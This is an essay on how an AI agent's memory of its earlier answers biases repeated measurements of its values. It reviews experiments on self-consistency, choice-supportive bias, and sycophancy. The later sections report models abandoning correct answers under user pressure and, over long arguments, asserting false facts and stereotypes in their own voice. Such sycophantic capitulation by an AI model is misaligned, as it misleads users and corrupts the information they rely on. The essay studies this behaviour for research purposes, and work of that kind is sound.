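# How an AI agent's memory of its earlier answers affects measurements of its values

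## How an agent's earlier answers come back to it

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it read files, call other programs and carry out tasks over many steps. Researchers measure an agent's values much as psychologists measure people's, by asking questions, and they repeat the questions later to see whether anything has changed. Many agents now keep a memory that lasts beyond a single conversation. When researchers ask such an agent the same question again, its notes may include its first answer, which makes the second answer less reliable evidence of its values than it appears to be.

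### Context and persistent memory

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and leave alone in ordinary use. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each one it computes how probable every token in its vocabulary is as the next. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to language models, write this as

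$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\,\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ is all the text that comes before. That preceding text is the context. It includes the instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier turns. Yesterday's conversation can affect the next token only if some trace of it sits in the context or in the weights.

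A chat feels continuous because a program sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the service as stateless by default, so each request includes the full conversation so far. According to the guide, developers may also write the model's earlier turns themselves. The model's "earlier answer" is therefore text in the place where its answers normally go, and an experimenter can put any answer there.

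Persistent memory is text or data that an agent saves in one session and can read in a later one. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simple version, a folder of files that the model can create, edit and delete. When a developer switches the tool on, the service adds an instruction telling the model to check the folder first and to record its progress there because its context may be lost at any moment. In the worked example, a user asks for help with a customer's complaint, and the model lists the files, opens the one on customer-service guidelines and works from it. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, starts each session with a fresh context but can use notes it wrote in earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

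Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, reduces the cycle to two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ based on the new input $x_t$, its goals $g_t$, and what the reading operation $R$ retrieves from the memory $M_t$. (In these equations $x_t$ is a whole message, no longer a single token.) The writing operation $U$ then makes a new memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. An answer to a question about values is also an action, so $U$ uses it to make the new memory, and $R$ can retrieve it at a later step.

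An agent's earlier answer may not come back to it in the same words. Writing to memory usually involves more than adding a line at the end, and *Agent Memory* (2026) lists summarising, consolidating, linking and rewriting among the things that happen to an agent's store between sessions. Du warns that repeated summarising drops rare details and leaves a generic version of events. Months later, the agent could read its full answer, a paraphrase, a general rule drawn from it, or nothing. Products also differ in what they save. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the model in the Claude chat application saves facts about the user, such as a job, current projects and preferred style, and the list doesn't include the model's own opinions. The application can also search past conversations when a user asks, including any about ethics. Anyone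 testing such a system has to check what it stored.

### Value probes

A value probe is a question or task that a researcher gives an agent to measure what it values. Many probes come from questionnaires written for people, the best-known of which are by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each item in his portrait questionnaires describes a person in a sentence or two, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them. GESIS, a German social-science institute, documents the 21-portrait version that the European Social Survey uses. The seventh portrait describes someone who thinks that "people should follow rules at all times, even when no-one is watching". The respondent picks one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Researchers average the answers to this portrait and the other conformity portrait, and reverse the scale so that a higher number means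 the value is more important. They usually also subtract the respondent's average over all 21 portraits, because some people rate everything as important. The result measures how much conformity matters to the respondent compared with the other nine values in Schwartz's scheme.

Researchers have long used these instruments with people. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a revised questionnaire for 19 values on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups. The World Values Survey (2024) is blunter. Respondents rate how justifiable a named act is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In its 2017 American sample, 52.6% of respondents gave violence against other people a 1.

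Either kind of item can be given to a language model almost unchanged. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire and a task in which the model, playing a fictional character, decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar. *ValueFlow* (2026) asks ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values and has a second language model score the replies from 0 to 10. Whether these results should be called "values" is open to dispute. Ye and colleagues use such terms only for regular patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an inner state behind them. That definition is enough here, because a pattern of responses can change, and an agent's memory of its earlier answers can hide the change or cause it.

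### Noise, waves and drift

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and in normal use the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the picks are, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. With random picks, the same unchanged model can answer the same question differently on two runs. If a model answers the rule-following item with a 4 seventy percent of the time and a 3 thirty percent of the time, two independent runs will disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. A researcher who asked once in spring and once in autumn would often mistake this random variation for a change in the model's values. Researchers usually address this by asking many times in separate calls and comparing averages.

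One round of probes in such a series is a wave. Value drift is a change in an agent's values over its deployment, as distinct from noise in its answers. Researchers measure it as the difference between waves after allowing for noise. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same items to several chatbots twice a day in the weeks before the American midterm elections. The difference between two runs on the same day measures noise, and the difference between runs several days apart measures noise plus any drift. The largest drift, in Mistral's chatbot, came from a change of system. So a difference between waves can be real and have nothing to do with what the agent has experienced.

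*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measures drift by following simulated characters through many conversations and comparing each one's value position in the first two with its position over the whole history. Gemma-4-E4B drifted most, in 6.4% of characters by a strict criterion and 2.4% by a lenient one. The whole history includes the first two conversations, so the measure partly compares the start with itself and will tend to underestimate drift, particularly when histories are short.

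Kovač and colleagues borrowed a measure from developmental psychology that ranks a respondent's ten values by importance on two occasions and correlates the rankings, so that 1 means the same ranking both times. Instead of two dates, they used conversations on different topics (chess, a joke, a poem, grammar, history). For models playing no particular character, the average correlation was 0.84 for the most stable model and 0.17 for LLaMa-2-70b. All these models date from early 2024 or before, so the figures are out of date. The experimenters put each of the 40 portraits to the model separately, every time after the same conversation, so that no answer could influence another in the same wave. This does not prevent an agent from opening a file and reading its answers from the previous wave.

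### Why anyone tracks the values of agents with memory

Repeated testing would matter much less for a model without memory, since its weights don't change and each conversation starts from the same place. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) makes this contrast in terms of safety. If an agent resets after every task, a developer need only check the current prompt and tool calls. Once it keeps records, something it wrote long ago can affect what it does today, and a months-old summary can override new evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher.

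Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, a LessWrong essay, extends the argument to values. An agent that reasons and remembers its conclusions can end up applying unchanged principles in a new way. For example, if an agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs and stores that conclusion, its commitment to being helpful and harmless to people would cover quite different cases. Herd had only anecdotes to offer for such shifts in practice, and called the evidence noisy. An experiment supports the more general claim that stored text changes conduct. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of preferences such as thrift, impatience or a taste for risk, and then tasks to which those preferences were irrelevant. In all eight models, the preferences affected the settings that the agents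 chose when they called tools. The rate of degraded settings ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The preferences were planted, and nobody had asked the agents about their values, so the experiment leaves open whether a remembered answer to a question about values also changes conduct.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends repeatedly giving an agent the same set of probes, or a calibrated rotating variant, because users and regulators may otherwise keep relying on an outdated profile. This seems right, but it also means that the agents that most need repeated testing are the most likely to remember the test.

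### Three routes, and one question asked twice

An earlier answer can reach a later test in three ways. Both questions may be in the same conversation, so that the first answer is part of the context. The agent may have saved the answer, or something derived from it, and read it back in a new session. Or further training may have changed the weights using text that contained the answer. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, similarly distinguishes memory outside a model's parameters from memory within them, which includes direct updates to the parameters. The discussion here covers the first two ways. Both work through text in the context, which a researcher can read, change or remove before asking again, whereas a training update is harder to undo.

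Suppose an agent starts work as an office assistant in January. A researcher asks whether it would break a promise to one colleague to keep something quiet if keeping the promise would waste another colleague's afternoon. On a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly), the agent answers 2, and it saves a note: "Asked about promises. I would keep my word unless someone stood to be badly hurt." In June the researcher asks again. The agent reads its notes, as its instructions require, and answers 2 again.

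Perhaps nothing has changed since January. But suppose the agent has since dealt with several people whom its discretion had inconvenienced, and its notes on those cases have made it readier to speak up. If it were asked in June with those notes but without its January answer, it would say 4. This is its memory-free answer, the answer it gives when it has no access to its answers from earlier waves but keeps everything else it has stored. The researcher sees a 2 in both waves and reports perfect stability. This error is called freezing, in which recalled answers make the measured values look more stable than the memory-free answers are.

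Now suppose a quieter five months, in which nothing at work would have moved the agent from its 2 or led it to write anything about promises. The January question led it to write a note, which it has read before every task since, and repeated summarising has turned the note into "I do not break promises." In April the agent let a colleague make a pointless trip because it had promised someone else not to mention a cancelled meeting, and in June it answers 1. The researcher reports drift, which is correct in the sense that this agent now behaves differently, but the probe caused the change. This is measurement-induced drift, a change in answers or conduct that comes from earlier value probes, and an identical agent whom nobody had questioned would not show it. The June figure is therefore misleading if the researcher wants to learn about other agents of the same make, which nobody tests.

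One error lowers the reported drift and the other raises it, and both can occur at once. A single January note can keep the June answer at 2 while changing how the agent treats promises in its ordinary work, where no one is scoring it.

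## Holding to an answer because it is one's own

The office assistant that answered 2 in January, and 2 again in June with its note in view, could have reached the June answer in several ways. The simplest is copying, where the model reproduces an answer from its context without working on the question. Another is anchoring, the influence that any number or answer in view has on a judgement, whatever its source. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. They asked people to estimate the share of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

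The assistant might also treat its January answer as evidence, the way a doctor trusts a diagnosis in her own old notes because she knows she examined the patient. Or it might keep the answer because the note presents it as its own, which is the self-consistency effect. (Machine-learning researchers also use "self-consistency" for a technique of sampling many answers and taking the most common one, which is a different thing.)

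Two matching answers look the same under all of these explanations. The explanations come apart once an experimenter changes the earlier answer or credits it to someone else. Roughly, they predict the following:

| Why the answer stays the same | If the experimenter plants a plainly wrong answer | If the experimenter credits the answer to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model keeps it | The model keeps it |
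| Anchoring | Some pull towards it, weak on an easy question | The pull is as strong as before |
| Evidence | The model drops it, because the question itself is better evidence | The pull depends on how reliable the other model seems |
| Self-consistency | The model drops it if the question is easy enough | The pull disappears |

### The two-turn experiment

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested most of these predictions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. In the first turn of their experiment, a model gets a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and replies in a fixed form, "My answer is:a" or "My answer is:b". For Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model and the main subject of the study, they set the wrong option 50% above or below the true latitude, aiming for the model to get about three-quarters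 of the questions right.

In the second turn, the model sees the question again, receives advice attributed to another model, and gives a final answer. The experimenters made up the adviser, its answers, and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it, or was neutral, with "xx" in place of the adviser's answer.

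The experimenters also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. In half the trials, the answer appeared where the model's turns normally go, and they pointed it out to the model as its original answer. In the other half, they replaced it with "xx" and told the model so. Either way, they told the model that it could change its original answer. They counted a change of mind whenever the final answer differed from the first, even if the model could not see the first. The two kinds of display, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy gave 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each condition, and Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o answered 500. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, answered only 150 per condition because of the cost.

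The experimenters never asked the model how confident it was. They took the raw scores that it gave to the tokens for the two options at the point where it was about to name one, and converted them into probabilities:

$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of option $i$, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how evenly confidence is spread across the options. They fitted $\tau$ on 40,000 other questions so that answers with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. For Gemma 3 12B the best value was 3.3. At that value, an option whose score leads by 3.3 gets 73% confidence, compared with 96% from the unadjusted scores. Measuring confidence this way also adds nothing to the model's context. A person who has just given an answer and a confidence rating remembers both, and a psychologist cannot replace that memory with "xx".

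Averaged over all the kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible, the model changed it only if the adviser disagreed. It never did so with neutral advice, which the design implies was given in 12,000 of the visible-answer trials. When the answer was hidden, the other averages imply that the model changed it in about 12% of trials with neutral advice. That advice gave the model no reason to reconsider, so these changes came from random sampling and small differences between the two prompts.

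Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, after a regression allowed for the advice. The neutral trials are the clearest test because "xx" contains no information, so confidence should not change. When the first answer was hidden, confidence stayed almost exactly the same (an average discrepancy of 0.001), but when the answer was visible, confidence ended up 0.21 too high.

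The effect also appeared in the larger models. Showing a model its earlier answer lowered the rate at which it changed that answer by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and 15.3 in GPT-4o, and raised confidence by 0.18 and 0.14, respectively. OpenAI does not release token scores for o1-preview, but that model changed its answer 42.6% of the time when the answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed, so the experimenters did not continue that analysis.

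I would put less weight on the size of the effect in GPT-4o than in Gemma 3 12B. In neutral trials, GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when the answer was hidden and 0.7% of the time when it was visible. But its confidence fell by about 0.15 in the hidden trials, when it should not have changed, and rose by about 0.14 in the visible trials. About half of the gap in confidence therefore comes from something in the hidden condition that lowered the model's confidence, perhaps the unusual statement that someone had replaced its answer. A new session containing only the question would have been a better measure of how the model answers without memory of its earlier answer.

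### What the three controls rule out

To test for copying, Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two two-digit numbers, and in some trials replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed its answer in 74.5% of trials when shown the wrong answer and in 8.8% when shown its real one. A model that copied the answer shown as its own would have kept both at the same rate, so the model tested must have been processing the question.

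The model still kept an obviously wrong answer in a quarter of the trials, though that average includes trials where the imaginary adviser backed the wrong number. A larger problem is that the even-number task is so easy. The model has a strong reason to depart from the visible answer when that answer is obviously wrong, but almost none when both options look about equally good, as they do in many questions about values. On those questions, a model could copy the visible answer freely without the control detecting it.

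The next control tested whether the model might favor its earlier answer simply because that answer is in the context, while its knowledge of real latitudes comes from its weights. The experimenters invented 400 cities with four-letter names and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. The model got 76% of the questions right, much as before. It changed its mind in 17.2% of trials with its earlier answer visible and 33.2% with it hidden, a gap of 16 points, compared with 19.4 in the main experiment. The main text reports no significant difference between the two gaps, while a caption in the supplement calls the effect with invented cities significantly lower. Either way, most of the effect remained, so a general preference for text in the context can't account for much of it.

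The ownership control matters most for agents with memory. The experimenters told the model that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size, and seeing that answer no longer had a detectable effect. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference well within chance. This is strong evidence against anchoring, because an anchor should work whoever supplied it (Tversky and Kahneman's came from a wheel).

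The ownership control does not settle whether the model was treating its own answer as evidence, because the experimenters also told it that the other model's accuracy was unknown. A model weighing evidence could reasonably ignore an answer of unknown quality and still give some weight to its own, if it usually gets three-quarters of such questions right. The paper's discussion leaves both readings open, attributing the effect to a drive for self-consistency and later describing visible answers as "proxies for the underlying evidence that generated them". An experiment that credited the answer to a separate copy of the same model, with the same accuracy, could separate the two. The effect should return if the model is weighing evidence, but not if it is holding to an answer because it is its own. Kumaran and colleagues did not run this experiment, and their controls appear to cover only Gemma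 3 12B.

### Ownership in evaluations and in newer models

People remember an option they chose as better than it was and the one they rejected as worse, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues looked for the same bias in language models, using two kinds of task, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (AAAI 2025).

The memory task followed a design for people. A model chose between two options five times, with ten features listed for each option, and then had to say which feature belonged to which option. Although all the information was still in context, most of the 17 models matched good features to the option they had chosen more accurately than to the one they had rejected. Larger models in the same family were generally less biased, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. OpenAI's models instead tended to attribute any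 feature, good or bad, to the chosen option.

The evaluation task did not require recall. One agent chose between two candidates, each described by three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics. Another agent learned of the decision and commented on the neutral characteristics, and GPT-4o scored the comments from −5 (hostile) to 5 (favourable). All 19 models commented negatively on the neutral characteristics of the rejected candidate, and most were favourable or even-handed about those of the chosen one. The 284 people who did the same task, nearly all with a degree or studying for one, were biased too, with average scores of 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one. The models were also biased in scenarios about life choices, personal preferences, public policy and healthcare, which are closer to value probes than questions about latitude are.

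Zhuang and colleagues then changed the words "was chosen" in the prompt to "was chosen by you". The average score for the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the score for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3. The commenting agent had not made the choice, so this suggests that telling an agent it made a choice is enough to strengthen the bias. This is weaker evidence than the ownership control, though. The standard error on the 2.30 is 2.09, which is larger than the rise, and the paper tests chosen against rejected under each wording but doesn't test one wording against the other. Some of the bias may also be reasonable inference, because an agent that knows only that someone rejected a candidate can fairly suspect that something was wrong with the candidate.

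Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of shown and hidden answers on a 2026 model. The closest experiment is in *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The researchers told each model to write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked the model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it the argument. They either gave no source for the argument or noted that the model had produced it in a separate earlier session. The text was otherwise identical.

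The note made every model more likely to abandon its correct answer, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 64.3% to 83.0% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by less than one point for Gemma 4. Here ownership drew models away from the answer they had just given and toward a text from an earlier session, which is closer to an agent reading its own notes than the latitude experiment is. The note was also misleading, because it left out that the experimenters had ordered the model to argue for the option the text supported. Like the ownership control, this experiment can't show whether models acted out of loyalty to their own words or trust in them.

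It is hard to say whether the effect is shrinking as models improve. Within the Qwen3.5 family, it fell from 18.7 points in the smallest model to 2.9 in the largest, which agrees with Zhuang and colleagues' finding about size. But o1-preview, the strongest model in the latitude experiment, showed the largest gap between hidden and visible answers. Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, so their results may not hold for agents that deliberate before they answer.

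Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. He later showed them their answer and let them either pass it on to an imaginary user or withdraw it. Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while confidence calculated from token scores mostly predicted the two about equally well. In Gemma 4, adjusting the model's internal activity along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often it withdrew its answers. Every model saw its own answer before deciding, so the experiment can't show how much seeing it mattered. But if a researcher asks an agent in June how sure it is of its January answer about promises, "very sure" may mostly mean that it will stand by that answer.

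### Whether holding on is a mistake

On a factual question with nothing new to consider, a model has no reason to become more confident because it can see its own answer. Let $q$ be the question, $\theta$ the model's weights, $a_1$ its first answer, and $c$ the correct option. Then

$$P(c = b \mid q, \theta, a_1 = b) = P(c = b \mid q, \theta)$$

The first answer came from the question, the weights and a random draw by the sampling software. The draw contains no information about latitudes, so anyone who already has the question and the weights, and can make full use of them, learns nothing about Ban Pa Sak from the answer. If the model's confidence in option b was 0.7 before it said "b", it should be 0.7 afterwards. If the draw had produced "a", confidence in "a" should still be 0.3.

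Asking again does not help much either, as Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, show. When most of a model's repeated answers to a question are wrong, they tend to be wrong in the same way, and for many questions every wrong answer was the same one. They summarise the situation in a quantity that they call the truth margin:

$$\Delta = p - \kappa(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that an answer is right, and $\kappa$ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If half of its wrong answers fall on the same option, $\Delta$ is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and a majority vote over enough samples will find the right answer. If nine-tenths do, $\Delta$ is 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14, and adding samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer, because sampling the same model again changes neither $p$ nor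 $\kappa$.

A model can persist in an answer without seeing it. Shen and Yao had models answer directly and then solve the same question with step-by-step reasoning. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles based on short stories, Qwen3-8B returned to the same wrong answer in 61.9% of the cases where its direct answer had been wrong. The figure was 26.2% on the harder general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, probably in part because those questions offer more options. If the second request left out the first answer, as the paper's description suggests, the persistence came from the weights. So an agent may repeat itself without any self-consistency effect. Evidence for the effect would be a difference between its answers with and without the earlier answer in view.

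The equation above assumes that the model can get as much out of the question now as it did the first time, but an agent often can't. Its January answer may rest on an hour of reasoning, or on documents that it no longer has. The answer is then a summary of lost work and deserves as much weight as that work did. This defence of keeping an earlier answer fails for the Gemma models in the latitude experiment, which answered with a single letter and saw the whole question again. It is more plausible for o1-preview, if its reasoning from the first turn was no longer available in the second.

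The model still has to judge how good its own work was. Shen and Yao tested a similar judgment by giving Qwen3-8B two unlabelled answers from different stages of its own reasoning and asking it to choose. It picked the later answer in more than 95% of cases. On MuSR, it never picked the earlier answer when only that answer was right.

Consistency could also be useful for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In one of the human experiments that Kumaran and colleagues discuss, people first made a yes-or-no judgement about which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their earlier judgement. One explanation is that committing to a judgement spares the brain from keeping track of every other possibility, and that actions usually can't be undone. The point about keeping track of possibilities does not apply to a language model, which calculates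 a fresh probability for every option each time it answers, whether or not it has committed to one. The point about actions might apply to an agent whose colleagues have already acted on what it said.

### Questions without a correct answer

None of these experiments asked a model the same value question twice with its first answer shown or hidden, so applying their results to value probes is partly inference. One conclusion still applies in full. If an agent can see its first answer when it gives a matching second one, the two answers count as fewer than two observations of its values, and as only one if the agent never departs from a visible answer. This holds whether or not the question has a correct answer, because it concerns what the researcher can learn about the agent's tendencies.

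The effect should also matter most where an agent's fresh answers vary most. In the hidden trials with neutral advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer more often the less confident it had been, and the relationship was close to linear. If a model splits 70 to 30 on the rule-following portrait, two fresh answers disagree in 42% of cases, and a visible first answer could remove nearly all of that disagreement. With a 95 to 5 split, only 9.5% would disagree, so there would be little to remove. I expect many value questions to resemble the 70 to 30 case, with several adjacent points on a scale that are all defensible.

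Repeating earlier answers can create lasting differences between identical agents. Suppose a company deploys two identical assistants, and in January one happens to answer a survey question with 4 and the other with 3. Each saves its answer and repeats it in every later wave. A researcher would see two agents with slightly different and perfectly stable characters, although the difference came only from chance in their January answers.

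Other parts of the argument do not carry over to questions about values. Calling a model overconfident makes sense only if its answer can be wrong, so the 0.21 has no direct equivalent for a question about promises. An experimenter also cannot plant an answer that is wrong in the way that 37 is wrong as an even number. The nearest substitute is an answer the agent almost never gives when asked afresh, such as a 6 from an agent that nearly always says 1 or 2. The ownership control works without changes, since an experimenter can credit an answer about values to another model.

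Some evidence suggests that models hold moral answers less firmly than factual ones. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, models gave up their answers most often on moral disputes, at 80.8%, compared with 20.9% for elementary mathematics. Those were multiple-choice questions with an official answer, and the models were facing arguments, so the experiment does not show what a model would do if it saw only its own earlier answer. The result could mean that a visible earlier answer has more influence on moral questions, because models have so little else to keep their answers stable.

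The harder problem is that holding to an earlier answer can be right when the subject is values. If the office assistant has told its colleagues that it keeps confidences, people will have confided in it on that basis, which gives it a new reason to keep them. A questionnaire reply that only the researcher saw creates no such reason for the assistant to give the same number again.

I think consistency is part of what it means to have values. We would doubt that a person cared about honesty if they rated it highly on Monday and dismissed it on Tuesday for no reason. But this is a reason to want an agent whose fresh answers agree with each other, rather than one whose answers agree only when it can see the note.

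People do rely on memory for some of their values, however. Someone who gave up meat ten years ago, after much thought, may no longer be able to reconstruct the arguments and may keep to the decision because they remember making it. Few would say that this person's real view is the one they would give if they forgot the decision. An agent's note could play the same role, more plausibly if it records a resolution, such as "I would keep my word unless someone stood to be badly hurt", than if it records only a score, such as "2". It is fair to count a resolution as part of the agent's values if it came out of a real case. There is less reason to do so if the agent wrote it in a few seconds because a researcher had asked it to pick a number.

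## Reversing an earlier answer under challenge

In the two-turn experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B never changed an answer it could see when the imaginary adviser stayed neutral. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it could see that answer and 85.0% of the time if it could not. An agent that rereads its old answers can hold on to them too firmly when nobody objects and still give them up too readily when somebody does.

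### How far one contradiction should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the change in confidence that a piece of advice warrants. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. If b is correct, the adviser had a 30% chance of picking a, and if a is correct, a 70% chance. So

$$P(b \mid \text{adviser picks } a) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

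The model should lose 0.17 of its confidence and stay with b. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants. In this example, its confidence would fall by 0.43 to 0.37, and it would switch to a. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as warranted. If the adviser had picked b, the correct confidence would be 0.90, and the model would end up at about 0.91.

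The 2.58 needs careful interpretation because Kumaran and colleagues calculated the ratio trial by trial, and it becomes very large when the warranted change is tiny. It is undefined for an adviser with 50% accuracy, because the warranted change is zero.

The confidence levels at which the model switched are firmer evidence. With two options, a model following Bayes' rule should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Its switching point, the confidence at which it is as likely to switch as to stay, should therefore be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for advisers of 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy. Gemma 3 12B's switching points were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. It usually deferred to the 50% adviser, which is no better than a coin toss, when its own confidence was 0.7. Above each switching point, the rate of reversal dropped steeply.

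Kumaran and colleagues also examined the trials in which the model could see its earlier answer. After they subtracted the confidence boost from seeing it, opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have. This overreaction and the boost partly cancel. After opposing advice, confidence was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and only 0.09 too high when it was visible. A researcher who tested only the visible case might conclude that the model handles contradiction quite well.

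### From "are you sure?" to twenty-five turns

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to yield to a user's view at the expense of its own judgement. Kumaran and colleagues argue that their result is more specific, since a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement, and theirs hardly did. The advice also came from another model, so there was no user to please. They do suggest that their result and sycophancy share a cause in training on human ratings of answers.

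*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early test in 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked ten models "are you sure?" after they had answered, and the models changed 46% of their answers. That same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced such reversals to training, in which human raters, and the automated raters trained on their judgements, tended to prefer agreeable answers to correct ones.

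The bare question "Are you sure?" has much less effect on recent models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 very short moral stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. They then replayed each question and answer, added one line from the user, and asked for a final verdict. As a control, they ran the same replays without the added line and subtracted that reversal rate. Averaged across models, "Are you sure?" and two insults each raised the reversal rate by 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points, and a user stating the opposite opinion raised it by 12 to 13. The 46% from 2023 is a raw reversal rate on classification tasks, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much models have improved.

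Even a mildly stated opposite opinion could reverse the model's answer. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 of its fresh answers. When the user said they were fairly confident that pouring the water was wrong, the model agreed.

Gupta and colleagues found that, across five tests of small open models, having the user name an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points. A model may keep its answer when told "I think you are wrong" but still switch to C when told "I think the answer is C".

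Longer arguments wear models down further. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who replied to whatever the tested model had just written, for up to 25 turns. In 100 conversations the user's opening question rested on a false fact, and in another 100 on a stereotype. The test counted a collapse only when the model asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. These are the percentages of conversations that had collapsed by the fifth and the twenty-fifth turn:

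| Model | False fact, turn 5 | False fact, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model never gave the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the models tested, and it also played the user and judged the replies, which may have biased the results in its favour. But a human who labelled 100 of the turns without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 88% of them.

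The high rates depend on the user adapting. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with fixed scripts from an older test, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed in 20% of conversations by the fifth turn, compared with 50% with the adaptive user. The model's position weakened most often under emotional appeals, in 44.3% of turns that used one, compared with 21.6% of turns with plain disagreement. Few researchers who repeat a questionnaire will plead with the agent, but its ordinary users might do so between waves.

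### Correction and capitulation

Reversing an earlier answer is sometimes the right response. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON-Bench, the test from which Tang and colleagues took their scripts, because its user never offers a valid reason to change. A model that ignores good arguments therefore scores as well as one that rejects only bad ones. The SPINE conversations have the same problem, because their user is always mistaken.

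To separate the two, an experimenter needs questions with known answers and a model that gets some of them wrong at first and others right. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, a small program updates two counters over many rounds, and the model says whether one of them ends above or below a given number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 65 when the user wrote "I don't think your answer is right." It did so by reworking the problem. It showed calculations in 15% of its replies without pressure and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges, and the great majority of those recalculations reached the correct answer.

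Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones when presented with an opposite opinion. When it replied to pressure without showing any calculation, it reversed its answer 98% of the time. A researcher using a single reversal rate would classify both models as yielding.

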